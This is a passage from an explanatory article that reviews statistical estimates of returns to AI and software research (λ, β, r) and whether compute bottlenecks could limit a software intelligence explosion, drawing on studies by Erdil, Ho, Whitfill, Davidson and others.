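| λ = 1 | 1.000 | 0.135 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| λ = 2 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.135 | 0.011 |
| λ = 4 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.135 |

The 16 numbers add up to 3.58, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. The three combinations with an r of 2 have 3/3.58, or 84%, of the probability, up from 19% in the prior. Combinations with an r of 1 have 15%, and those with lower values of r have about 1%.

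The posterior for λ has changed much less. The values 1, 2 and 4 each have a probability of about 32%, up from 25%. The probability of 0.5 has dropped to 4%, because it would require a β of 0.25, which isn't on the grid. The posterior for β is similar, with 0.5, 1 and 2 about equally likely.

The high values form a diagonal ridge. Moving along it multiplies λ and β by the same factor, which leaves r and the predicted growth unchanged. A larger grid would have a longer ridge because the data do not limit its length. In the full calculation, the priors limit how far it extends.

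The same thing happens with real data. For computer vision, the ratio between the top and bottom of the 90% interval for r fell from about 1,400 in the prior to 3 in the posterior. For λ and β, it fell from about 160 to about 20.

The full calculation also lets scaled θ vary, which makes the ridge wider in some places than in others. When G^λ is large, the formula for final A gives approximately

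r ≈ growth-rate ratio − ln(scaled θ)/(β × ln G)

If research input rose 16-fold, changing scaled θ from 1 to 2 lowers the implied r by about 0.25 when β is 1, but by only 0.06 when β is 4. The data therefore determine r more precisely when the exponents are large. A larger rise in research input also makes the estimate more precise, because it increases ln G.

Ho and Whitfill point out that the estimates of λ are above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They call this unrealistic and blame the lack of data, but hope that the estimates of r are still reasonable. One could require λ to be at most 1, as Tadepalli does in a theoretical model, but this would remove the part of the ridge where r is best determined, so the posterior for r would probably become wider.

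A forecasting model that needs λ and β separately has to get one of them from another source. By default, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a λ of 0.4 and takes an r of about 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' results. Dividing λ by r gives a β of 0.32. With a λ of 0.8, the same r would have given a β of 0.64. The ratio has some support from data, but the separate exponents, which affect how quickly progress accelerates, depend on the assumed λ.

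### Sampling the posterior

On the grid, finding the probability of the data only required adding up 16 numbers. The full calculation has four parameters, so a grid with 100 values of each would have 100 million cells, and the half-Cauchy priors have no upper limit where the grid could end. Erdil and colleagues instead used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws samples from the posterior without calculating the probability of the data.

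The simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, takes a random walk through possible parameter values. At each step it proposes a move and compares prior × likelihood at the new point with prior × likelihood at the old one. The probability of the data is the same at both points, so it cancels. The algorithm always accepts a move to a more probable point, but accepts a move to a less probable one only some of the time. On the grid above, it would accept a proposed move from λ = 2 and β = 1 to λ = 2 and β = 2 13.5% of the time, and the reverse move every time. Over many steps, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

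Ridges slow this process down. To get from λ = 2 and β = 1 to another high-probability point, such as λ = 4 and β = 2, both parameters have to change together. Changing one at a time means passing through a point with a much lower probability.

Most statisticians would use a gradient-based sampler such as NUTS (the No-U-Turn Sampler), which uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves and is usually much more efficient than a random walk. But it calculates each move in small steps, and a step size that suits a broad part of the posterior can be too large for a narrow part. The error in the calculated path then grows rapidly, which is called a divergence, and the sampler may miss part of the posterior. Erdil and colleagues found that NUTS could perform poorly when there was little data.

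They had more success with a cruder method called differential evolution Metropolis, which doesn't use slopes and so can't diverge in this way. It runs several random walks at once and bases each proposed move on the difference between the positions of two other walks. Suppose one walk is at λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and another is at λ = 4 and β = 2. The difference is 3 in λ and 1.5 in β. Adding half of it to a third walk at λ = 2 and β = 1 gives λ = 3.5 and β = 1.75, where r is still 2. Once the walks have spread out along the ridge, many proposed moves therefore follow it.

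### Reading a posterior for r

Each draw contains a value for each of the four parameters. Dividing λ by β within each draw gives a list of values for r. With 10,000 values sorted from lowest to highest, the median is halfway down the list, and the 90% credible interval runs from about the 500th value to the 9,500th. The probability that r is above 1 is the share of draws in which λ is larger than β.

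The ratio r = λ/β has to be calculated for each posterior draw before it is summarized. For computer vision, the 90% intervals are 0.29 to 6.02 for λ and 0.22 to 4.05 for β. Dividing the lowest λ by the highest β, and the highest λ by the lowest β, would give a range for r of 0.07 to 27. The actual interval is 0.82 to 2.42, because draws with a high λ usually have a high β too. The mean of r is also a poor summary because a few very large values can dominate it, and under the prior it is infinite.

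Published percentiles bound the probability that r is above 1. If the 5th percentile is 0.8 and the 25th is 1.2, the probability is between 75% and 95%. Epoch AI correctly describes results like this as not statistically significant, because the 90% interval includes 1, but r can still be much more likely to be above 1 than below it. The prior gave even odds, whereas a posterior probability of 80% would make r four times as likely to be above 1 as below it.

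Summaries often give only the medians. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall between 1.2 and 1.9, though they add that the uncertainty is substantial. Medians alone don't show how much probability lies below 1, which matters more for a software intelligence explosion than whether the best estimate is 1.2 or 1.9.

A credible interval also leaves out uncertainty the analyst didn't put into the calculation. Erdil and colleagues entered the doubling time for vision as exactly nine months, although the original study's 95% interval ran from 3.55 to 25.40 months. With the same growth in the number of authors, the ends of that interval would give growth-rate ratios of about 3.7 and 0.5. This range reflects uncertainty about the growth rate alone, yet it is wider than the published interval for r.

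The interval also assumes that the law is correct, and one observation isn't enough to test that. A model with four adjustable parameters can match almost any single growth rate, so a good fit isn't evidence for it. For Stockfish, by contrast, hundreds of observations could have contradicted the model.

### How the time scale affects the answer

The main weakness of the method is its time scale for θ and σ, which uses the growth-rate ratio in reverse to predict efficiency growth from r. The time scale doesn't use the observed efficiency growth, so it doesn't count that evidence twice, but it makes steady growth the typical case before the data are considered. A posterior median close to the growth-rate ratio is partly a result of this choice, so it isn't independent confirmation that the ratio is right.

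The effect is clearest when progress is slow. Suppose that over ten years research input doubled four times but efficiency doubled only once. One explanation is that efficiency grew steadily and r is 0.25. Another is that λ and β are both 1, so r is 1, but the field started far below its steady pace. In that case, the formula for final A gives 2 = 1 + scaled θ × 15, so scaled θ is 1/15. The half-Cauchy prior gives only a 4% chance of a value that low, so the posterior puts more weight on low values of r.

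The second explanation may still be right. A field starts below its steady pace when its research input has only recently begun to grow quickly, as it did at AI companies after ChatGPT's release. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to attribute slow progress partly to diminishing returns, and they describe the choice of time scale as "quite significant".

A time scale that didn't depend on r would weaken this effect. If λ is 1 in both explanations, the first requires an initial growth rate of 0.069 a year and the second 0.018, which is less than a fourfold difference. With Erdil and colleagues' time scale, scaled θ differs 15-fold. But to use a time scale that didn't depend on r, analysts would have to decide in advance how fast the field was likely to progress, and if they overestimated this, slow progress would again look like a low r.

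The same assumption can make the estimate of r too high when progress is temporarily fast, as it was for Stockfish. If Erdil and colleagues had known only Stockfish's average growth rate, their Bayesian method would probably have given a median above 1, compared with the 0.825 they got from the full series.

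## Estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models

In 2024, Erdil and colleagues applied this Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill re-estimated r for vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. All the medians are above 1, but most of the 90% intervals include values below 1.

| Field | Round | Research input | Period of the efficiency data | Median r | 90% interval | Chance that r is above 1 |
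|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2024 | Authors | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 75–95% |
| Computer vision | 2025 | Papers | 2012–2022 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 50–95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2024 | Authors | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 75–95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2025 | Papers | 2015–2019 | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 | 50–95% |
| Language models | 2025 | Papers | 2012–2023 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | over 95% |
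| Satisfiability solvers | 2024 | Authors | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | over 95% |
| Linear programming solvers | 2024 | Authors | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 50–75% |

Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates in the 2025 round run from 1.2 to 1.9. The vision median rounds to 1.3, so the 1.2 is presumably the median for reinforcement learning.

### The chance that r is above 1

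The last column of the table follows from the percentiles. In 2024, the 5th and 25th percentiles were 0.82 and 1.24 for vision and 0.46 and 1.10 for reinforcement learning. Both fields have the same range in the last column because 1 lies between the two percentiles in each.

Interpolating between the percentiles gives a chance of about 87% that the value exceeds 1 for vision, and about 78% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has the higher median but the lower chance because its posterior is wider. For linear programming, the 25th percentile was 0.68 and the median 1.08, so the chance is about 55%.

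For the 2025 round, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles show only that the chance is between 50% and 95% for vision and reinforcement learning. If the 2025 posteriors have roughly the same shape as the 2024 ones, the chance is about 80% for vision and 65% for reinforcement learning.

The width of an interval depends heavily on how much research input grew. Over the period, the number of authors rose roughly 600-fold in vision, but only about sixfold in reinforcement learning and in satisfiability solvers, and about fourfold in linear programming. The top of the 90% interval is 3 times the bottom for vision, 8 times for reinforcement learning and nearly 13 times for linear programming.

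The prior also has more influence when the data are weak. It has a median of 1, and all four posterior medians from 2024 lie between 1 and the growth-rate ratio:

| Field | Growth-rate ratio | Median r | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | −1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | −5% |
| Satisfiability solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | −15% |
| Linear programming solvers | 1.51 | 1.08 | −29% |

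Someone using only the growth-rate ratio would therefore get about the same answer for vision but be much too confident about linear programming.

### Why the 2025 estimates are lower

Between the two rounds, the median fell from 1.44 to 1.26 for vision and from 1.58 to about 1.2 for reinforcement learning. New evidence about efficiency probably didn't cause these drops, because both rounds rely on the same published trends. Ho and Whitfill also used the earlier paper's OpenAlex tags and followed it in choosing vague priors under which exponential growth is the typical outcome.

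The clearest difference is that Ho and Whitfill counted papers instead of authors. For this to explain the change in the vision estimate, papers must have grown at about 0.73 a year, compared with 0.64 for authors. Papers per author would then have risen about 2.5-fold in ten years. For reinforcement learning, the gap would have to be larger, with papers growing at about 0.6 a year and authors at 0.46.

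A 2.5-fold increase in papers per author seems large, since any rise in authors per paper would have reduced it. The two counts may also cover different years. If Chan and colleagues are right that the 2025 round counted authors too, there must be another explanation.

The change is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. The two vision intervals overlap from 0.82 to 2.09, and neither median is unlikely under the other posterior. But the estimates are not independent, because both assume a nine-month doubling time for vision. If that assumption is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction, and averaging them would not remove the error.

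### The estimate for language models

Language models have the highest median estimate of the three AI fields and the only interval entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill say this points towards a software intelligence explosion, but they describe both their data and their model as flawed.

The lower bound of the interval for r is only 7% above 1, and it would have been about 1 if efficiency had doubled every 9.0 months instead of every 8.4. The 2024 study that measured the trend gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the doubling time. At 14.3 months, the median for r would be about 1.1 and its interval would start near 0.6. As with vision, the published interval for r leaves out the uncertainty in the doubling time.

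The high median also depends more on the count of papers than on fast progress. If the 2025 medians are close to the growth-rate ratios, as the 2024 median for vision was, we can work out roughly how fast each count grew:

- vision papers: 0.92/1.26 = 0.73 a year
- language papers: 0.99/1.89 = 0.52 a year

Efficiency grew only about 8% faster in language than in vision, but the number of papers grew about 30% more slowly. If language papers had grown as fast as vision papers, r for language would have been about 1.4, and its interval would have included 1.

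Papers are a doubtful measure of the research behind language models. Ho and Whitfill also measure research input by combining OpenAI's staff and compute, which implies an r slightly below 1.

Ho and Whitfill also object that the Jones law sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, a problem that would remain even if we knew r exactly. With enough researchers, the law predicts almost unlimited progress in a few minutes, but experiments take time and some discoveries have to come after others. They mention an alternative equation from the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits what extra researchers can achieve at once. This equation avoids the problem but is harder to estimate.

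### Comparing the fields

The median estimate of returns to research is higher for language than for vision, but the two intervals overlap from 1.07 to 2.09. If the posteriors were independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there would be about a one in five chance that r is higher for vision.

The order of vision and reinforcement learning is even less certain. In 2024, reinforcement learning had the higher median estimate, 1.58 against 1.44 for vision. In 2025, its median seems to have been slightly lower than vision's, about 1.2 against 1.26, even though nobody had measured efficiency again in either field.

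Because the intervals overlap so widely, the data can't rule out that the real values of r differ between fields by a factor of two. The fields also use different measures of efficiency, training compute for vision and game frames for reinforcement learning, so even a precise comparison wouldn't show which field's research does more to reduce the cost of AI.

For the same reason, the five medians above 1 are weaker evidence than they might appear. They cover only three fields and share a model, a set of priors and a measure of research effort. If academic publications grow more slowly than real research effort, all five estimates are too high.

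### The separate estimates of λ and β

The 2024 posteriors for λ and β give some odd results:

| Field | Median λ | Median β | Median λ divided by median β | Median r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.48 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 2.14 | 0.65 | 3.31 | 3.54 |
| Linear programming solvers | 1.26 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 1.08 |

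All four medians for λ are above 1. Taken literally, a λ of 1.41 means that doubling the number of vision researchers makes progress 2.7 times as fast. In the 2025 round, λ averages 1.40 across the three AI fields and β averages 1.01.

The priors help explain why Ho and Whitfill trust the ratio more than the separate exponents. Suppose the data established only that r was exactly 1.44. Because the two priors are identical, each with a median of 1, the adjustment would be split equally between the exponents. The median for λ would rise to √1.44 = 1.2, and the median for β would fall to 1/1.2 = 0.83. The method therefore tends to produce a λ above 1 whenever r is above 1, even if the data contain no evidence that researchers make each other more productive. The published medians for vision are both about 18% higher than these values, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

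The posterior for λ is also wide enough to allow for a good deal of duplicated work. The results are consistent with the usual view that λ is below 1 but don't support it.

r has to be computed from the individual posterior draws because the median of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the medians. For linear programming, the median of λ divided by the median of β is 0.98, while the median of r is 1.08. The difference is small compared with the interval, but it puts the two estimates on opposite sides of 1.

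### Satisfiability and linear programming solvers

The two kinds of solver give an idea of how much r can vary between types of software. A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. A linear programming solver finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply several shops from several warehouses.

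The number of authors grew at almost the same slow rate in both fields. The large difference in r comes almost entirely from efficiency, which doubled about 10.5 times in 21 years for SAT solvers and about 3.2 times in 20 years for linear programming solvers.

The efficiency figure for SAT solvers is a rough inference from a study by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues assumed that hardware efficiency doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, and gave algorithms the same doubling time.

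But Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, and doubling that number doesn't necessarily double a solver's speed. If hardware had doubled solvers' speed only every three years, and algorithms had contributed equally, the growth-rate ratio would have been 2.8 instead of 4.17. On the other hand, "at least as much" means that algorithms may have contributed more than hardware, which would make the ratio higher. Progress also varied between problems, with efficiency doubling in less than two years on some and taking much longer on others.

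The interval furthest above 1 comes from one of the least precise measurements of efficiency. The threshold of 1 also has no special meaning for SAT solvers, because a better solver doesn't do the research that leads to the next one. An r of 3.5 therefore does not imply that progress will accelerate.

The central estimates for software range from 0.825 for the chess engine Stockfish to 3.54 for SAT solvers. Some of this variation comes from differences in measurement, but an estimate for one field is still an uncertain guide to another. Forecasters who use the results for vision or language have to assume that automated AI research will resemble those fields.

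### How later authors read the results

Chan and colleagues rely on the 2025 round to argue that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they acknowledge that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial. Their conclusion fits the medians, but the rough calculation above gives about a 20% chance that r is below 1 for vision and about a 35% chance for reinforcement learning.

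They also use the results to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. They take the average exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that AI systems do all the research and that nothing else limits it. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months in total if the first takes 4.5 months.

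This calculation depends on the exponents that Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. Halving both leaves r at 1.39 but lowers λ − β to about 0.195, so the same tenfold acceleration takes 17 doublings and about 32 months. With λ at 0.4, the GATE model's default, it takes about four and a half years. Averaging the fields also gives vision and reinforcement learning two thirds of the weight, although the systems now taking over AI research are language models.

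Chan and colleagues point out that applying these estimates also assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. Most of the AI estimates measure training efficiency, which lets a company build a more capable system with the same compute, rather than run more copies of it. Doubling efficiency could be worth more than doubling the number of researchers, because many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. It could also be worth less, and there is little evidence either way.

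Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2024 paper for a different conclusion, that studies of software find no self-sustaining acceleration when the research workforce is fixed and AI systems don't contribute to research. In the Jones law, such an acceleration would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. The posteriors for vision, reinforcement learning and the solvers can't support this conclusion, because their priors rule out a negative β. The Stockfish data can support it, because that estimate used no such prior and β was still well above zero.

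Anson Ho, who worked on both rounds, has since become more doubtful about a software intelligence explosion. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho describes the estimates as very uncertain and straddling 1. Ho says the faster efficiency trend should raise r "several-fold", but as shown earlier, it would only about double r. For language, the median would rise from 1.89 to roughly 4, assuming research input grew no faster.

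Ho gives more weight to the scale dependence of past gains, which would make the estimates too high. Ho doesn't quantify this effect but now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely, though still possible.

Tadepalli's more recent estimate of 1.07, based on company staff rather than publications, has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

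## Counting compute as well as researchers

AI researchers usually have to train models with and without a new idea to find out whether it works. These experiments need computing power, and developers spend far more on such research than on the training runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute only 9.6% of that to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and basic research. They found that final runs also took a minority of the total at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%).

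An estimate of r that counts only researchers attributes to them progress that came from running more experiments. Suppose the number of researchers doubles, experimental compute rises eightfold and efficiency quadruples. Efficiency has doubled twice and the number of researchers once, so counting only researchers gives an r of 2. But compute has doubled three times, and if compute and researchers matter equally, research input has doubled twice (the average of one and three), so r is 1.

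Leaving compute out does not change the estimate when compute grows at the same rate as staff. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so their rough estimate of 1 would be the same with or without compute.

More compute may also have made new ideas easier to find. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggests that each new scale of hardware gave researchers a new supply of easy improvements, because nobody had tried to design algorithms for that scale before. Counting compute as a research input doesn't fully correct for this. If hardware stopped growing, the supply of easy improvements would run out, and returns would be lower than in the past.

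### The estimate for OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025 using both staff and compute. They combined the two growth rates in a weighted average:

growth of research input = compute share × growth of compute + (1 − compute share) × growth of staff

The compute share is the share of the research budget spent on compute. It serves as compute's weight because a company gets the most research for its money when an extra dollar of compute adds as much research as an extra dollar of staff. If the company spends two dollars on compute for every dollar on staff, 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more staff, so it should add twice as much research. Compute then gets a weight of 0.67 and staff a weight of 0.33. The weights add up to 1 if doubling both inputs doubles research effort, an assumption economists call constant returns to scale. Cunningham and colleagues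 point out that this assumption doesn't make the model less general, because λ accounts for any duplicated work.

Ho and Whitfill's figures are 1.3 a year for compute, 0.85 for staff, 1.1 for efficiency and 0.67 for the compute share:

growth of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1/1.15 = 0.96

Compute contributes 0.87 of the 1.15, or about three quarters. Counting staff alone would give an r of 1.1/0.85, or 1.29, so including compute lowers the estimate from above 1 to just below it. The same change would lower Tadepalli's estimate from 1.07 to 0.80. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model omits experimental compute, potentially one of the biggest bottlenecks.

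The compute share comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, giving a share of 59%. Ho and Whitfill get about 75% when they count only research staff, include equity pay, and use a broader definition of research and development. They use the average of the two estimates, 67%, and say it may change over time.

Epoch AI's breakdown offers a rough check. Subtracting final training runs from the $5 billion leaves about $4.5 billion for research compute. If salaries are 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume for AI companies, OpenAI's staff cost about $1.75 billion, which makes the compute share 72%. The $1.75 billion includes staff who don't do research, so the true compute share could be higher.

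The choice hardly affects r, which is 0.99 with a share of 0.59 and 0.93 with a share of 0.75. A bigger problem is that spending measures the value of compute only if companies can buy as much as they want at the going price. If OpenAI wanted more chips than it could get, extra compute was worth more to it than its budget implies. Cunningham and colleagues note that the shares would still reflect what the company believes about the value of each input.

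The growth of compute matters more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, a growth rate of 0.59. Falling hardware prices might add 0.26, based on the 1.3-fold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues used. Compute would then have grown at about 0.85, the same rate as staff, and r would be 1.29. Growth was probably faster before 2024, and it seems to have picked up again after 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The method assumes steady growth, so it is poorly suited to growth this uneven.

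### Using a faster efficiency trend

Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.1 for efficiency means a threefold improvement each year. The benchmark study from 2025 found a sixfold improvement, a rate of 1.79, which raises r to 1.79/1.15, or about 1.56. The table also includes the guess of tenfold a year from *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The last column multiplies r by 0.33, as the next part explains.

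| Yearly improvement in efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute | With compute held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6 times | 2.11 | 1.56 | 0.51 |
| 10 times | 2.71 | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The efficiency and input data should cover the same period, so the sixfold trend suits these staff and compute figures better than the threefold trend. But it may still make r too high, since neither the staff figure nor the compute share properly counts the research that AI tools were doing by 2025.

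### If compute stops growing

During a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would supply more research labour as they became more efficient, but the computing power for experiments would stay the same. An r of 1.56 reflects growth in both inputs, so it can't be compared directly with the threshold of 1.

The adjustment depends on how research effort combines labour, L, with experimental compute, K. Ho and Whitfill start with a standard formula called Cobb–Douglas:

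research effort = K^0.67 × L^0.33

Doubling L while K stays fixed multiplies research effort by 2^0.33, or 1.26. It takes about eight times as much labour to double research effort. If L grows in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency therefore adds only a third of a doubling to research effort, and progress accelerates only if

(1 − compute share) × r > 1

With a compute share of 0.67, r has to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill conclude that correcting for this puts all their estimates below 1. The language estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.62, the vision estimate from 1.26 to 0.42, and the OpenAI estimate from 0.96 to 0.32. Only the top of the interval for language stays above 1, falling from 3.21 to 1.06.

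The compute share matters much more here than it did for r itself. The language estimate is 0.77 if compute makes up 59% of the budget and 0.47 if it makes up 75%. The estimate would reach 1 only if compute made up less than 47%.

The correction is also meant for an r that already counts compute. Multiplying the staff-only figure of 1.29 by 0.33 gives 0.43, which is still too high because the staff-only figure attributes the effect of past compute growth to researchers. The estimates based on papers may have the same problem if the number of papers followed the number of researchers more closely than it followed their compute.

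Progress could still speed up a lot at first if the corrected value is below 1. Under Cobb–Douglas, a thousand times as much labour produces about ten times the research effort with no new compute. If λ is 1, progress would initially be ten times as fast, then slow down as ideas got harder to find.

### The elasticity of substitution

Cobb–Douglas assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ (sigma), is 1. This elasticity measures how well labour can substitute for compute. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. For example, if the company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2.

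A more general formula allows any constant value of σ:

research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If K and L both start at 1, γ (gamma) is the initial compute share. Whitfill and Wu worked out when an explosion can happen on fixed hardware:

- If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. Enough labour can make up for a lack of compute, so the condition is the original one, r above 1.
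- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is (1 − compute share) × r above 1.
- If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and research effort can't rise above a fixed ceiling however much labour there is. Progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case a constant team of humans could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

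The ceiling can be low or very high. Davidson calculated it for several values of σ in the 2025 essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, assuming that compute and labour start out equally important. The table adds the ceilings for a compute share of 0.67. Both columns assume that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort.

| σ | Largest possible speed-up, compute share 0.5 | Largest possible speed-up, compute share 0.67 |
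|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times | 14 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 55 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Davidson was responding to Epoch AI, which cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the same value holds for AI research, unlimited numbers of superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress by a factor of at most about six, or less than three with the higher compute share.

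### Estimating substitution at AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of computing power and the amount of research compute. Their basic regression was

ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage/price of compute)

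Each company had its own constant, so lasting differences between companies wouldn't affect the result. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. On this evidence, labour and compute look like strong substitutes. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies increased their compute per employee by even more than the price change, so a growing share of their spending went to compute.

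They then considered that useful experiments might have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Research effort would then depend on how many such experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. To allow for this, they added training compute to the regression. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

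The same history can give both answers, as this invented example shows. Suppose a company's staff stays constant while compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and its research compute rises 300-fold. Compute per employee rose 300-fold as its relative price fell 10-fold, so σ is about 2.5. Now suppose that the compute needed for each near-frontier experiment also grew 300-fold. The company can run as many of these experiments as before, although each costs 30 times as much relative to an employee's wage. It didn't replace any experiments with labour despite the higher relative price, so σ is zero.

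The data partly explain this reversal. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this implies a constant number of frontier experiments, and that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation.

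Denain and Wu's figures suggest that one third is far too low a ratio of research compute to training compute if "training" means only final training runs, since OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on other research as on those runs. If the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor, it wouldn't bias σ, but nobody knows whether the real ratio was constant.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different data and methods:

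| Data or method | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. However, when the compute prices change, even the basic regression's σ falls below 1, to 0.89, which makes compute and labour mild complements.

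Whitfill and Wu see an advantage in each version. The basic version uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Do values from manufacturing apply to AI research?

Davidson doubts that they do. Studies of manufacturing typically cover a roughly twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated AI research could raise the ratio by several orders of magnitude. Most also cover short periods, and longer studies tend to find a higher σ because companies have time to reorganise. A workforce of fast AI systems might reorganise research within weeks. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of having workers who are cleverer or think faster.

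On the last point, Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If they are right, the ceiling of 2.7 for a σ of 0.71 is too low, because better human researchers alone would exceed it. But the survey was small, and none of the respondents has seen such a company.

Direct estimates don't settle the question either. Whitfill and Wu's basic regression supports Davidson, but their regression with frontier experiments implies a tighter bottleneck than in manufacturing. Some forecasters still use economy-wide values. Tadepalli's central value for substitution between research tasks is 0.61, taken from the GATE model. That value would imply a low ceiling if it also applied to experiments.

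### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Davidson also argues that research depends on the number of experiments rather than on compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so both labour and experiments would increase during a software intelligence explosion. Forethought likewise notes that past algorithmic improvements made experiments more efficient.

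If σ is below 1, this would make a big difference, because it removes the ceiling on research effort. But experiments would also have been getting cheaper in the past, and an estimate of r has to include that. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the effective amount of experimental compute grew at 1.3 + 1.79 = 3.09 a year. Research input then grew at

0.67 × 3.09 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 2.35

and r falls from 1.56 to 1.79/2.35, or 0.76. Since both inputs now grow along with efficiency, r only has to exceed 1, but it still falls short.

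The Cobb–Douglas correction gave 0.51 for the same data, so allowing for experiments that need less compute brings the figure closer to the threshold of 1. It can't raise the figure above 1, because the two calculations reach 1 at exactly the same rate of past efficiency growth. With OpenAI's input figures, that rate is about 3.5 a year, a 33-fold annual improvement. Davidson's argument therefore weakens the case for a hard ceiling, but estimates that fall below 1 under Cobb–Douglas stay below 1.

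A sceptic can also reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that more efficient algorithms don't let a company run more of them if it uses the efficiency gains to make its largest models more capable. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments probably fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. One commenter on the essay objected that each company may have kept its own number of these experiments steady by spending more. Davidson was not confident about the trend, and Denain and Wu's figures cover too short a period to show it.

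The evidence on whether small experiments are enough is mixed. Henry Josephson, of the University of Chicago's XLab, reported in 2025 that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a researcher with little compute would have underestimated the Transformer but still seen that it was better than the LSTM, and that small experiments would have been enough to evaluate most of the later components.

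### Does past growth in compute rule out a bottleneck?

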